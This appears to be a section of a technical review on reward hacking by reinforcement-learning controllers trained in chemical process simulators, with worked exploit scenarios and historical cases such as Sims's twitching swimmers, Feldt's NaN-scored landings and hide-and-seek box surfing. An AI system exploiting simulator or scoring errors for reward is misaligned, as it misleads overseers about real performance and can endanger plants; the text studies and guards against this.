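Many properties come from simpler formulas with coefficients fitted to measurements. The databank of ChemSep, the column simulator used with COCO, stores a minimum and a maximum temperature with each one. Taylor and Kooijman, in *ChemSep Tutorial*, print the full record for benzene, which contains two fits for the heat capacity of the gas. One is a polynomial for 50 to 1,000 K. In J/(mol·K), it is

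$$C_p = 29.525 - 0.051417\,T + 1.1944\times10^{-3}\,T^2 - 1.6468\times10^{-6}\,T^3 + 6.8461\times10^{-10}\,T^4$$

The other uses an exponential and covers 200 to 1,500 K, so it can serve as a reference for the polynomial above 1,000 K. The table compares the two and also gives the heat needed to warm 10 mol/s of benzene vapour from 1,000 to 1,500 K.

| | Polynomial | Reference fit |
|---|---|---|
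| Heat capacity at 1,000 K, J/(mol·K) | 210 | 212 |
| Heat capacity at 1,200 K | 262 | 226 |
| Heat capacity at 1,500 K | 548 | 242 |
| Heating duty, 1,000 to 1,500 K | 1,585 kW | 1,143 kW |

The polynomial and the reference value agree to within 1% at the polynomial's upper limit, but at 1,500 K the polynomial gives more than twice the reference value. At that temperature, its last three terms are about 2,687, −5,558 and 3,466. The heat capacity is the small remainder after these terms nearly cancel, and the fit constrains that remainder only within the temperature range of the data.

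The simulator obtains the duty from the enthalpy, which is the integral of the heat capacity over temperature. AVEVA's *Correlation 1 (Polynomial)*, from the manual of another commercial simulator, confirms that the software uses the integrated form even when the user enters heat capacity coefficients. The heat capacity at 1,500 K is 126% too high, but the duty is only 39% too high because the integral includes temperatures just above 1,000 K, where the polynomial is still fairly accurate.

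If heat costs 40 per MWh, the simulator calculates a heating cost of 63.4 per hour when the correct cost is 45.7. A policy whose reward includes this cost will avoid high temperatures more than it should. It will miss some opportunities, but it does not exploit the error.

The policy can profit from the error when it sells heat. Suppose the gas arrives at 1,500 K from a unit outside the simulation, and the policy earns money by cooling it to 1,000 K to raise steam. The simulated revenue is 63.4 per hour for heat worth 45.7, so the policy will favour hot gas over better uses of the plant. The errors would cancel if the same polynomial governed both heating and cooling, because a stream heated and then cooled would return to its original enthalpy. But flowsheets can use different property packages for different units. With the reference fit in the heater and the polynomial in the cooler, a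 policy could circulate benzene between them and earn 17.7 per hour from energy that does not exist.

The most dangerous case involves a single heater, where the policy sets the power and the simulator calculates the outlet temperature. At 1,143 kW, the polynomial gives about 1,408 K, while the reference fit gives 1,500 K. A policy rewarded for running as hot as possible below a limit of 1,410 K could choose this setting, which would heat the real equipment to about 90 K above the limit. Real benzene would also decompose at these temperatures, but the simulator would show this only if someone had included the reactions.

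Replaying the actions with the reference fit would expose the false income at once, though a tighter tolerance would not.

### Water's vapour pressure at 300 °C

Extrapolation can also be nearly harmless. The Antoine equation gives a liquid's vapour pressure from three fitted constants. A common set for water, fitted between 1 and 100 °C, is

$$\log_{10} P = 8.07131 - \frac{1730.63}{T + 233.426}$$

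with $P$ in mmHg and $T$ in °C. At 300 °C, three times the upper limit, it gives about 89.5 bar. The true value is 85.9 bar, so the error is only 4%.

The Antoine equation extrapolates better than the heat-capacity polynomial because its form has a stronger physical basis. Thermodynamics implies that the logarithm of a vapour pressure is close to a straight line when plotted against the reciprocal of absolute temperature, and the Antoine equation has nearly that shape. The polynomial uses powers of temperature because they were convenient for fitting a curve, so nothing keeps it accurate beyond the last measurement.

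This example is milder still because the Antoine equation overestimates the pressure. Suppose a policy may heat a boiler until the pressure reaches 88 bar. The equation gives that pressure at 298.8 °C, about 3 degrees below the temperature at which real water reaches it, so the policy stops slightly early and loses a little output.

A formula can return a value for a property that does not exist. Water has no vapour pressure above its critical temperature of 374 °C, because liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. The Antoine equation may be accurate at 300 °C, but it still gives a vapour pressure of 291 bar at 400 °C. A flash calculation that used this value could predict boiling in a fluid that cannot boil, and a control policy could then be rewarded for separating two phases that are not there.

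Equations of state also contain such fitted formulas. In a cubic equation, the alpha function describes how the attraction between molecules changes with temperature, and engineers usually fit it to vapour pressures, which end at the critical point. sigmamu's *Extensions of alpha-functions to super-critical regions*, the documentation of a thermodynamics library, warns that extrapolating beyond that point gives large errors in density, enthalpy and entropy. A suitable extension should keep falling towards zero, but Soave's widely used function reaches zero near 1,700 K for methane and then rises again. The extension must also join the original function smoothly, since a kink would make the calculated enthalpy jump at the critical temperature.

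### Mixture parameters that are wrong or missing

Activity-coefficient models such as NRTL need parameters for each pair of components. These are harder to extrapolate than a vapour pressure, because data at one temperature do not determine how the parameters change with temperature. The two-component liquid in the discussion of false phase splits separated because its interaction coefficient was 3, which is above 2. Suppose that value came from measurements at 300 K. A constant coefficient of 3 and a coefficient of $900/T$ fit those measurements equally well. At 500 K, the constant coefficient is still 3 and the liquid separates, but $900/T$ gives 1.8 and the liquid stays mixed. A reward based on separating two layers would then depend on the choice of formula.

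Parameters can also fail at compositions outside the range that mattered to the person who fitted them. The *2026 Thermo Engine Interface Flyer* (2026) from DDBST, a German company that sells thermodynamic data and software, gives the example of a column producing nearly pure acetone. The separation is hardest between 90 and 100 mol% acetone, where the correct separation factor, a measure of how much more readily one component evaporates than the other, falls to about 1.16. Distillation stops working at a factor of 1. DDBST tested parameter sets in Aspen Plus and found that those for NRTL and the similar Wilson model would give very unrealistic results for pure acetone, although they might be adequate elsewhere.

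If a model gave a relative volatility of 1.3 instead of 1.16, purification would look much easier. With all the vapour condensed and returned to the column, going from 95% to 99.5% acetone takes about 16 ideal stages at 1.16, but only 9 at 1.3. The 1.3 is hypothetical, and a real error could go either way. A policy rewarded for purity would spend most of its time between 95% and 99.5%.

If COMSOL's database has no NRTL or cubic-equation interaction parameters for a pair of compounds, COMSOL sets them to zero and adds a warning to the model. This may do little harm in a cubic equation if the molecules are similar, as with two neighbouring hydrocarbons, but it makes NRTL treat the pair as an ideal mixture.

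A simulator that treats ethanol and water as an ideal mixture omits their azeotrope. At atmospheric pressure, the real mixture has an azeotrope at about 89 mol% ethanol, where vapour and liquid have the same composition, so an ordinary column cannot purify dilute ethanol beyond that point. If a policy earned money only for ethanol of at least 95 mol%, every sale from the simulated column would be of a product that a real one could not make. The usual checks would not reveal the error, because the mass balance would close, a stability test would pass and two different flash algorithms would agree.

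### What the software does at the limit

The most common protections against missing or extreme values are designed to keep a simulation running. AVEVA's *Configure the equilibrium options for a Fluid Type* describes two ways to estimate missing NRTL parameters in one of the software's methods. The software can fit them to azeotrope data or calculate them with UNIFAC, which predicts how molecules interact from the groups of atoms they contain. If the user selects both, the software tries the azeotrope data first. These estimates are usually a better guess than zero, but both options are off by default. COMSOL is stricter with UNIFAC than with NRTL and will not use UNIFAC unless every required group parameter is available.

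Taylor and Kooijman explain that ChemSep uses a default of $7R/2$, or 29 J/(mol·K), when a component has no ideal gas heat capacity. This value suits a small molecule such as nitrogen, but the heat capacity polynomial for benzene gives 82 J/(mol·K) at room temperature. If a component resembling benzene had the default value, a policy could therefore heat it in the simulator with about a third of the energy it really needs. The tutorial also tells users to leave unknown values marked as missing, because replacing them with zeros can have serious consequences.

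Other programs extrapolate within limits. CoolProp, an open-source library of accurate fluid properties, allows temperatures up to 1.5 times the maximum, for consistency with the reference program REFPROP, and has flags to skip the checks. Its developer, Ian Bell, explained this in reply to Yates (2025), *Values obtained for T above maximum for model*, which asked about using the library above its maximum temperatures to calculate the energy of chemical reactions. Whether the result is reasonable depends on the model, and Bell added the warning "caveat emptor".

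A program can also clamp a value, which means keeping it within set limits. AVEVA clamps the result of one liquid-density formula to between −10⁶ and 10⁶ to avoid infinite values, but this range still allows physically impossible densities. It includes negative values, and if the units are kg/m³, its upper limit is more than 40 times the density of osmium, the densest metal.

Warning limits can be just as loose. A user's Aspen log in the forum thread *bioethanol plant case* contains a warning that the calculated vapour pressure of a component, which appears to be cellulose, exceeded the maximum allowable value of 10³⁵ pascals (10³⁰ bar) at the upper temperature bound. A vapour pressure wrong by a factor of a thousand would normally pass this check. The same log contains a warning that another of the component's parameters is below its lower bound, so Aspen does have narrower checks for some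 inputs.

A tighter clamp would reduce many errors but could also change their direction. If a program held benzene's heat capacity at its 1,000 K value for all higher temperatures, the heating duty in the earlier example would be 1,052 kW, which is 8% too low instead of 39% too high. This underestimate would give a policy a small incentive to use high temperatures, whereas the earlier overestimate discouraged them.

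### Why policies reach these conditions more often

An engineer normally starts with a working plant, chooses a property package to suit it, and changes a few settings at a time. A policy in training starts with nearly random actions. The limits placed on it are usually set for valves, heater power and pressures, and may have little to do with the temperature range in which a heat-capacity formula is valid.

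The difference grows when several settings vary together. Suppose a policy controls five settings, and the outer 10% of each one's range takes some property beyond the data it was fitted to. An engineer who changes one setting at random and leaves the others at normal values has a 10% chance of leaving the fitted region. A policy that chooses all five at random has a chance of $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. In a training run of 50,000 steps, about 20,000 would have at least one extrapolated property.

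The policy should become less random as it learns, but it may not return to the fitted region, because the most profitable operation is often at an extreme, such as the highest permitted temperature or a purity where the last impurities are hard to measure. An error that raises the calculated profit there further rewards the policy for staying, while one that lowers it drives the policy away, as with the policy that avoided paying for hot benzene.

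Faster property calculations can make the problem worse. Dynamic simulators sometimes replace a rigorous model with a simple approximation that is accurate only within a limited region of temperature and composition. Clark's *Automatic Generation of Local Thermodynamic Approximations in Process Simulation* describes a method, developed at Purdue University, that automatically places several of these regions to cover the conditions a simulation needs, with an error limit set by the user. If an engineer prepared the regions from normal operation and kept them fixed during training, a policy could leave them even while the rigorous model remained valid.

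An engineer who saw ordinary distillation produce 99% ethanol would suspect the parameters, look for a warning and find the missing pair. But the training program passes only the reward to the learning algorithm, so a warning has no effect on what the policy learns unless someone logs range violations or ends the episode when they occur.

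## Controllers trained in industrial dynamic simulators

Nearly all the exploits described so far are constructed examples. This section covers projects in which engineers trained policies in detailed dynamic simulators to control columns, reactors and a fermenter. Two of the projects went on to run real equipment. None of the developers reports an exploit, but few of the projects included a test that would have revealed one, and some gave the policy far more room to exploit an error than others.

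### A glycol column at Shell Scotford

Shell's chemical plant at Scotford, near Edmonton in Canada, separates ethylene glycol from heavier glycols in a series of distillation columns. When an upset elsewhere cuts off the feed, operators put the columns into total reflux, returning all the condensed vapour to the columns and drawing off no product. This keeps the columns hot until the feed comes back. Operators do this work manually, and a column that cools too far takes a long time to restart.

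*AI Driven Autonomous Plant Operation for Shell Scotford* (Dalawampu, Thomerson and Smith, 2023) describes a policy trained to do this job on one column. The policy adjusted the steam valve, reflux flow and draw-off flow to hold three liquid levels between 40% and 60%, keep the vacuum system below 35 kPa, and bring the reflux to 60% of its normal flow during the wait and 100% for the restart. Training took weeks for each upset scenario, and the team varied the starting levels, weather, steam supply and other conditions.

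According to AVEVA's *AI-driven autonomous plant operation for Shell Scotford* (2023), the abstract of the same talk, the team trained the policy on a cut-down AVEVA model of the column, then tested it on a version of the operator training simulator, which plant staff use to rehearse emergencies. The 27 test cases included 18 upsets, such as a dip in the steam supply or an air leak into the vacuum column. The team compared the policy with recorded plant data, operators' experience and operators' runs on the full training simulator. The policy did very well in most cases and sometimes controlled the column more tightly than the operators had.

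The policy also used about 59% less steam than a baseline drawn partly from operators' performance and partly from historical plant data. A simulator error could distort the comparison with historical data even if the policy did not exploit it. For example, if the plant historically used 100 units of steam and the policy used 41 in a simulator that understates the heat needed to boil glycol by 10%, the real column would need about 45.6 units. The saving would then be 54% instead of 59%.

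### What a second simulator can reveal

The value of a second simulator depends on which errors it shares with the first. A policy's return in the training model and in the test model can be written as

$$J_{\text{train}} = J_{\text{plant}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shared}} + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}, \qquad J_{\text{test}} = J_{\text{plant}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shared}} + \varepsilon_{\text{test}}$$

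The difference between the two scores is $\varepsilon_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, so the shared error cancels. Suppose a policy would earn 80 on the plant, the shared error adds 15, and the training model's own error adds 10. The policy scores 105 in training and 95 in a test model whose only error is the shared one. The 10-point drop reveals the training model's own error but not the 15 points added by the shared error.

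Shell's test was well suited to finding faults in the cut-down model. A policy that relied on missing equipment or an oversimplified vacuum system would probably have done badly in the fuller simulator. If the test model also used shorter time steps or a better flash calculation, it could have exposed policies that exploited errors in the cut-down model's time steps or flash calculation. But if both models calculated a vapour pressure from the same faulty formula, they would give the same wrong answer. Dalawampu and colleagues do not say whether the models shared a solver or property data. It is plausible that the models did, since AVEVA also sells its dynamic simulator for building operator training simulators.

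The operators' runs and plant data are a partial safeguard. If the simulated column responds to a steam cut as the real one did, the model is probably sound for that manoeuvre. But a policy may find manoeuvres that no operator has tried, and for those there are no plant records to check the simulator against.

AVEVA later worked with NVIDIA on a policy for a column that separates propane from lighter gases. In simulation, the policy stabilised the column twice as fast as a manual operator. NVIDIA says a key advantage is that such a system can be "trained, tested, and proven entirely off-line" from the plant. If training and testing use the same simulator, the tests can't reveal an error in its solver or property data.

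### Recovery procedures for a vinyl acetate plant

Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019), in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*, trained a policy to recover from a malfunction in a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The pressure of the ethylene feed jumped to 120% of normal, and the policy had to restore the pressure in a vaporiser. It read seven measurements and, once a minute for 30 minutes, chose a new target for the existing PID controller, the standard feedback controller in chemical plants. The reward at each step was

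$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 50\,|s - 0.784|)$$

where $s$ is the vaporiser pressure and 0.784 is its normal value. The policy earned 1 for a perfect reading and nothing once the pressure was off by 0.02, or about 2.6%. The highest possible return was therefore 30. With a fixed target, the PID controller had not restored the pressure after 30 minutes, but the learned procedure did so within a few minutes. When the researchers randomised the size, speed and timing of the malfunction, the return still tended to rise during training.

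This design leaves little room for an exploit. A solver error can raise the reward only by making the pressure look closer to normal, so a policy that already holds the pressure there has almost nothing to gain. The policy also acts only once a minute, which rules out exploits that need faster actions, such as switching between cheap and good feed within a five-second composition update. However, a pressure reading frozen at 0.784 by a failed calculation would still earn full reward, and the paper does not report how the training program handled failed runs.

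In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Controller Guidance with Integrated Self-Supervision for Process Control*, Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka used the same plant model with similar restrictions. Their policy could move its settings only within a band around the initial values, and it earned reward only when the plant was within 1% of its steady state. It also received a bonus for reaching states like those the existing controllers visit. The bonus should keep the policy near familiar conditions, where the simulator is most likely to be accurate.

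Another part of Bougie and colleagues' algorithm could make an exploit worse. It stores up to 20 of the policy's own best episodes and uses them as further examples to imitate. If one of those episodes had a high return because of a frozen reading, the imitation bonus would encourage the policy to repeat it. They do not report this happening.

### From the simulator to a real methanol column

Kubosawa's team then turned to the differences between simulators and plants, in *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control for chemical plants* (2022). They tested their system on a real methanol–water column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, explain how its three agents divide the work:

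- The first adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output matches the plant's measurements.
- The second uses the adjusted simulator to plan a change in operation.
- The third corrects the plan as new measurements arrive.

During a change in product purity, the team sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain. The operation still went adequately with the third agent's corrections.

A real column can expose errors that two simulators share. If the plan relied on a simulator artifact, the column would not follow it, and the third agent would have to make large corrections. Someone who looked only at the final purity could miss the problem, because the agent corrects for rain, a wrong heat-transfer coefficient and a solver error in the same way. A record of the corrections would be more informative, since large corrections in the same direction on every dry day would more likely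 come from a simulator error than from the weather.

The first agent's reward depends only on how well the simulator matches the plant, so it cannot earn a false profit, but it can offset one error with another. Kubosawa and colleagues point out that a faulty steam flowmeter and a change in heat loss can have the same effect on a column's heat balance, so an agent that adjusts both has no sound basis for choosing between them. Similarly, the agent could compensate for an error in methanol's calculated enthalpy by setting the wrong heat-loss coefficient. The simulated temperatures would match the plant's that day, but might not after a change in feed, because the two errors might no longer cancel.

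The researchers checked for this kind of problem by comparing the agent's estimates with laboratory samples, which were independent of the simulator. The test was short, covering only one day of plant data kept out of training. The better version of the agent estimated the feed purity with a mean squared error of 2.28, or a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the purity of the top product with a typical error of about 0.14 points.

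### Salt, heat and gold in Metso's simulator

Lang (2023) trained control policies in HSC Sim, which simulates tanks using Euler's method, for *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Agent for Advanced Process Control*, a master's thesis written with Metso. The first task was to dissolve salt in a tank of water and hold the chloride concentration at a target while the water flow fluctuated. Lang then added temperature control. The final policy controlled a gold-recovery process with three tanks in series. It adjusted five feeds of oxygen and cyanide to control the dissolved oxygen in each tank and the cyanide left in the last one.

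The policies learned to follow their targets, and the thesis describes no solver failures or suspicious gains in reward. One salt controller overshot its target and oscillated, which Lang attributes to the version of the policy used. The policies with several targets learned to control one variable after another. Both behaviours look like ordinary features of training.

Starting with the second salt-tank experiment, Lang capped the target concentration at 6 mol/L because salt has limited solubility. That cap may be slightly too high, since saturated brine at 25 °C contains about 5.4 mol of salt per litre of solution. The more familiar figure of about 6 mol is per kilogram of water. If the simulator let the concentration reach 5.8 mol/L, the policy would earn reward for a solution that could not exist at that temperature. Nothing in the thesis shows that this happened.

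After training, Lang loaded the salt policies into HSC Sim and changed the targets by hand. This tested how the policies handled new targets, but any solver error would have been the same as in training. Lang did not test the gold policy this way because HSC Sim could not yet supply an imported network with the past measurements it needed. Lang left a comparison with existing control methods to future work.

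### Two solvers and 387 kg of penicillin

The clearest solver discrepancy in these projects appears in Simethy's *Implementation and assessment of Advanced Reinforcement Learning methods*, a master's thesis written with the engineering company ABB. Simethy compared the original MATLAB version of IndPenSim, which simulates penicillin production in a 100,000-litre fermenter, with a Python version that had the same equations, constants and default recipe but a different integrator.

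| Simulated time | Python version | MATLAB version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.057 kg | 0.058 kg |
| 120 hours | 1,421 kg | 1,808 kg |

The Python version became unstable 120 hours into a 230-hour batch, so Simethy trained in the MATLAB version. At least one of the 120-hour yields must be wrong. This is an observed simulator error, but no policy exploited it.

Two good integrators with tight tolerances should agree closely on equations like these, so the gap suggests a loose tolerance or an overlooked difference between the programs. There is more evidence for the MATLAB version, because its developers compared the model with records from real fermenters.

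Simethy's reward was easier to exploit than a reward for holding a target. It grew with the penicillin concentration, so a simulator error that created penicillin would have increased the reward directly. The policy also adjusted six settings every hour for the last 160 hours of the batch. If its extreme actions crashed the simulator, the episode ended. Breaking constraints brought negative rewards, so in a batch that kept breaking them, the policy could have ended with a higher total reward by crashing the simulator, unless a crash carried its own penalty.

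Simethy tested one trained agent with process faults, sensor errors, different starting concentrations and different vessel dimensions. These tests changed the plant but not the integrator. Given the difference of 387 kg, the best agent's actions would be worth replaying with a tighter tolerance.

### Wider limits for a polyol reactor

Zhu, Rendall and colleagues gave a policy more freedom in a project with the chemical company Dow. *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how they trained it to run a simulated batch reactor that makes polyols, which are ingredients of polyurethane. The policy controlled the temperature and the feeds of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. The reward was highest if the product met its specification early.

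Within the plant's usual limits, the policy chose nearly the same feeds as an optimum other researchers had already calculated, and these feeds also resembled the plant's records. That agreement is good evidence against a large exploit. Zhu and colleagues then raised the upper limits, and the policy cut batch time by 18% by feeding the reactor faster, with pauses for the material to react.

The new strategy makes chemical sense, and the researchers judged it consistent with their prior knowledge, but it moved outside the conditions covered by the plant records. If the same amount of feed reacts in 18% less time, the average rate of heat release rises by about 22%, so a real reactor would need enough cooling to remove the heat at that rate. The faster batch could be a real improvement, a fault in the plant model or a simulator artifact, and prior knowledge alone is not enough to determine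 which.

### Why no exploit has been reported

A limited search of papers and websites found no first-hand report from 2024 to 2026 of a process-control policy gaining reward from a solver or property error. The closest published figures are van Kalmthout and colleagues' convergence statistics for a design agent, which did not control a plant.

Developers may have found such exploits and fixed them without publishing the details. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa, describes a procedure that could lead to this. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa used a simulator to train a policy to adjust two valves on a butadiene purification tower. When engineers could not easily explain the policy's behaviour, they sent the policy back for more training. The article does not describe the behaviour,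 which could have been an exploit, the result of a badly written reward, or an unfamiliar but sound strategy.

Operators then reviewed the policy's recommendations for six months before it took direct control. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and it has been in routine use for more than four years. This is strong evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can work on a real plant, although companies are more likely to publicise successes than failures.

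The table compares how the projects dealt with failed runs and what they checked.

| Project | Failed or implausible runs | Checks after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dalawampu and colleagues | No rule reported | Fuller simulator, operators' runs, plant data |
| Kubosawa and colleagues, 2019 | No rule reported | PID controller in the same simulator |
| Lang | Cap on the salt target | New targets in the same simulator |
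| Simethy | Episode ends after a crash | Faults and changed conditions |
| Zhu and colleagues | No rule reported | Known optimum, plant data |
| Control Global | Unexplained behaviour leads to retraining | Operator review, then live control |

None of these accounts describes replaying a trained policy's actions with a different solver, tolerance or property package, so lack of testing is the best-supported explanation for the absence of reported exploits. Without such a test, a modest exploit, such as a column that appears to settle in five minutes instead of ten, would look like good control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, lists simulator bugs among common failures and gives impossible behaviour as the typical symptom, which an exploit this small would not show.

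Several real exploits could easily go unreported. Suppose ten policies had exploited a simulator error, and their developers had a 10% chance of noticing each exploit and published 30% of the ones they noticed. Each exploit would have a 3% chance of being published, and the chance of no reports would be $0.97^{10}$, or 74%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the lack of reports is only weak evidence that exploits are rare.

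Researchers may also classify the problem differently. *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* (Liang, Xie et al., 2025) discusses the risk of simulator training as "model-plant mismatch". If an exploit failed on a real plant, engineers could easily record it under that heading and never look for a solver error. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun et al., 2025) describes policies exploiting false peaks in the critic's estimate of future reward, rather than errors in the simulator.

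There are also reasons to expect few exploits in the work published so far. Many academic benchmarks, such as a simple stirred reactor, have smooth equations and no flash calculation that could fail. For detailed simulators, the lack of reports may instead be due to narrow action limits and rewards for holding a target. The vinyl acetate work had both, and Shell's policy also had mostly fixed targets. The fermenter and the polyol reactor with raised limits would be better places to look for exploits, because their policies could gain more reward by pushing the process further.

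## Physics-engine errors exploited by evolved and trained agents

Researchers who simulate creatures and robots have reported the kind of exploit missing from the process-control literature. They use physics engines, which compute how bodies move, collide and rub against each other. Many of the cases come from two collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) adds cases from reinforcement learning and other fields.

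An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates in simulation and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. The score, called fitness, is the equivalent of the return in reinforcement learning. Both methods therefore favour behaviour that scores higher because of simulator errors.

### Swimmers that gained energy from Euler's method

In the early 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the networks that controlled their muscles. To evolve swimmers, Sims switched off gravity, added drag and scored each creature by its speed.

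The simulator first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in faster motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, gaining free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A mass on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$. With a time step of $h$, Euler's method gives

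$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit mass is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When we insert the new position and velocity, the terms containing $x_n v_n$ cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right) E_n$$

Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so each step multiplies the amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + (\omega h)^2}$. Geometrically, the true motion is a circle on a graph of $v$ against $\omega x$, but Euler's method moves along the tangent, which always leads outside the circle.

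With $\omega h = 0.1$, the energy grows by 1% per step. A full swing takes about 63 steps, so the energy, which should stay constant, rises by 87% per swing. The table shows the effect of faster motion with a time step of 0.01 seconds.

| Frequency (rad/s) | $\omega h$ | Energy gain per step | Energy after 1 second (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 2.7 |
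| 20 | 0.2 | 4% | 50 |

For small $\omega h$, the energy grows at a rate of about $\omega^2 h$ per second, so doubling the frequency quadruples the rate. If drag removes energy at an average rate $k$, the simulated oscillator gains net energy only when $\omega^2 h > k$. With $k = 0.5$ per second and the same time step, the threshold is about 7 rad/s, or slightly more than one swing per second. A creature that paddled more slowly would lose energy, as it should, which may be why the fault did not show in ordinary swimming.

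The spring model leaves out the energy that the swimmers' muscles supplied, but it explains why fast twitching would have helped them. The creatures' design may explain why they twitched small parts. In Sims's 1994 system, a muscle's strength depended on the larger of the two parts it joined, so a small flap on a large body could have a muscle strong enough to shake it very fast.

Impossible speeds are easy to see on a screen. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, describes a video that includes outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways. Lehman and colleagues report that the exploits were patched but do not say how. The 1994 system used a variable-step Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, so a better integrator probably fixed the problem with the swimmers.

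Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. The warning seems too strong for round-off. In single-precision arithmetic, rounding changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, while Euler's method in the example adds 1% to the energy at every step. A creature could probably use round-off only if something amplified it, such as subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers.

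The closest counterpart to the twitching swimmer in process simulation is a policy that makes the plant change too quickly for the simulator's time step to resolve. This happened with the drained vessel, whose simulated purity jumped between 0 and 1.

### Collisions, long time steps and a flying robot

Sims also evolved creatures to jump. Some exploited a fault in the collision code by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which caused an error that threw them into the air. The nearest equivalent in a process simulator is faulty code for a sudden event, such as a phase appearing or a vessel running dry.

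Other creatures scored well without exploiting any simulator error. When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also move fast as it toppled, so the flaw was in the scoring rule. Sims fixed the rule by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved bodies that made their simulation less accurate. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots shrank to only a few cells. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between two steps without the simulator detecting a collision. When the simulator detected the overlap, it pushed the cells out with an upward force, which added energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

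Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for the time step. In a process simulator, a policy could similarly gain from any rule that reduces accuracy in response to something the policy controls. For example, the simulator might retry a failed column calculation with a looser tolerance.

University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a student evolved soft robots for a simple task. The graph of the best score rose and then levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the robot had exploited a physics bug to fly away. The post warns that the same thing could happen in problems that are harder to visualise. Controlling a distillation column is one such problem, because a wrong purity value looks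 no different from a correct one.

### A perfect landing from a failed calculation

In 1997, the software researcher Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs that brake landing aircraft. An aircraft on a runway hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure once for every 10 metres of cable (Feldt, 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). The simulator used time steps of 62.5 milliseconds.

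A program received large penalties in four cases:

- the aircraft ran beyond 335 metres
- the force in the cable or tape exceeded 360 kN
- the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8 g
- the force on the hook exceeded the aircraft's structural limit

A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. In the version Lehman and colleagues tell, the programs created a braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

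Feldt (2002) had given a different account much earlier, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. Feldt wrote that the programs returned NaN ("not a number") at one point in the simulation. Computers use this value for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero.

The 2002 account is closer to the event and fits the software better. The simulator was written in Java, and the programs calculated with floating-point numbers. In Java, floating-point numbers that grow too large become infinity instead of rolling over to zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. An enormous force could therefore still have produced the NaN.

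NaN could also explain the perfect score. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number returns false. If the code adds a penalty only when the force is greater than 360 kN, a force of NaN incurs no penalty.

The task was supposed to be hard, yet programs solved it in very different ways, which suggested an error. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt began to suspect the simulator. The exploit soon spread through the whole population, and tracing one simulated landing made the fault easy to spot. Feldt corrected it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

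In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 landings each. The task was hard enough that even the best program failed 392 landings, and the average program failed about 1,300. The paper calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure because every program depends on it for its score.

A similar error can occur in a process simulator when a flash calculation fails and returns NaN for a product's purity. If the reward code grants a reward for every product and cancels it when the purity is below 0.95, the policy keeps the reward, because the comparison NaN < 0.95 is false. Code that grants the reward only when the purity is at least 0.95 gives the same result for every ordinary number but no reward for NaN.

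### Box surfing and ramps pushed through walls

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes two teams of agents trained with reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare.

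In early versions of the game, the play area had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it (−10 in the published version). The simulator had computed the endless running correctly, so the fault was in the rules of the game. A comparable mistake in a process model would be a waste tank with unlimited capacity, where a policy could send off-specification product forever.

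With the boundary in place, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million episodes. The seekers later learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter.

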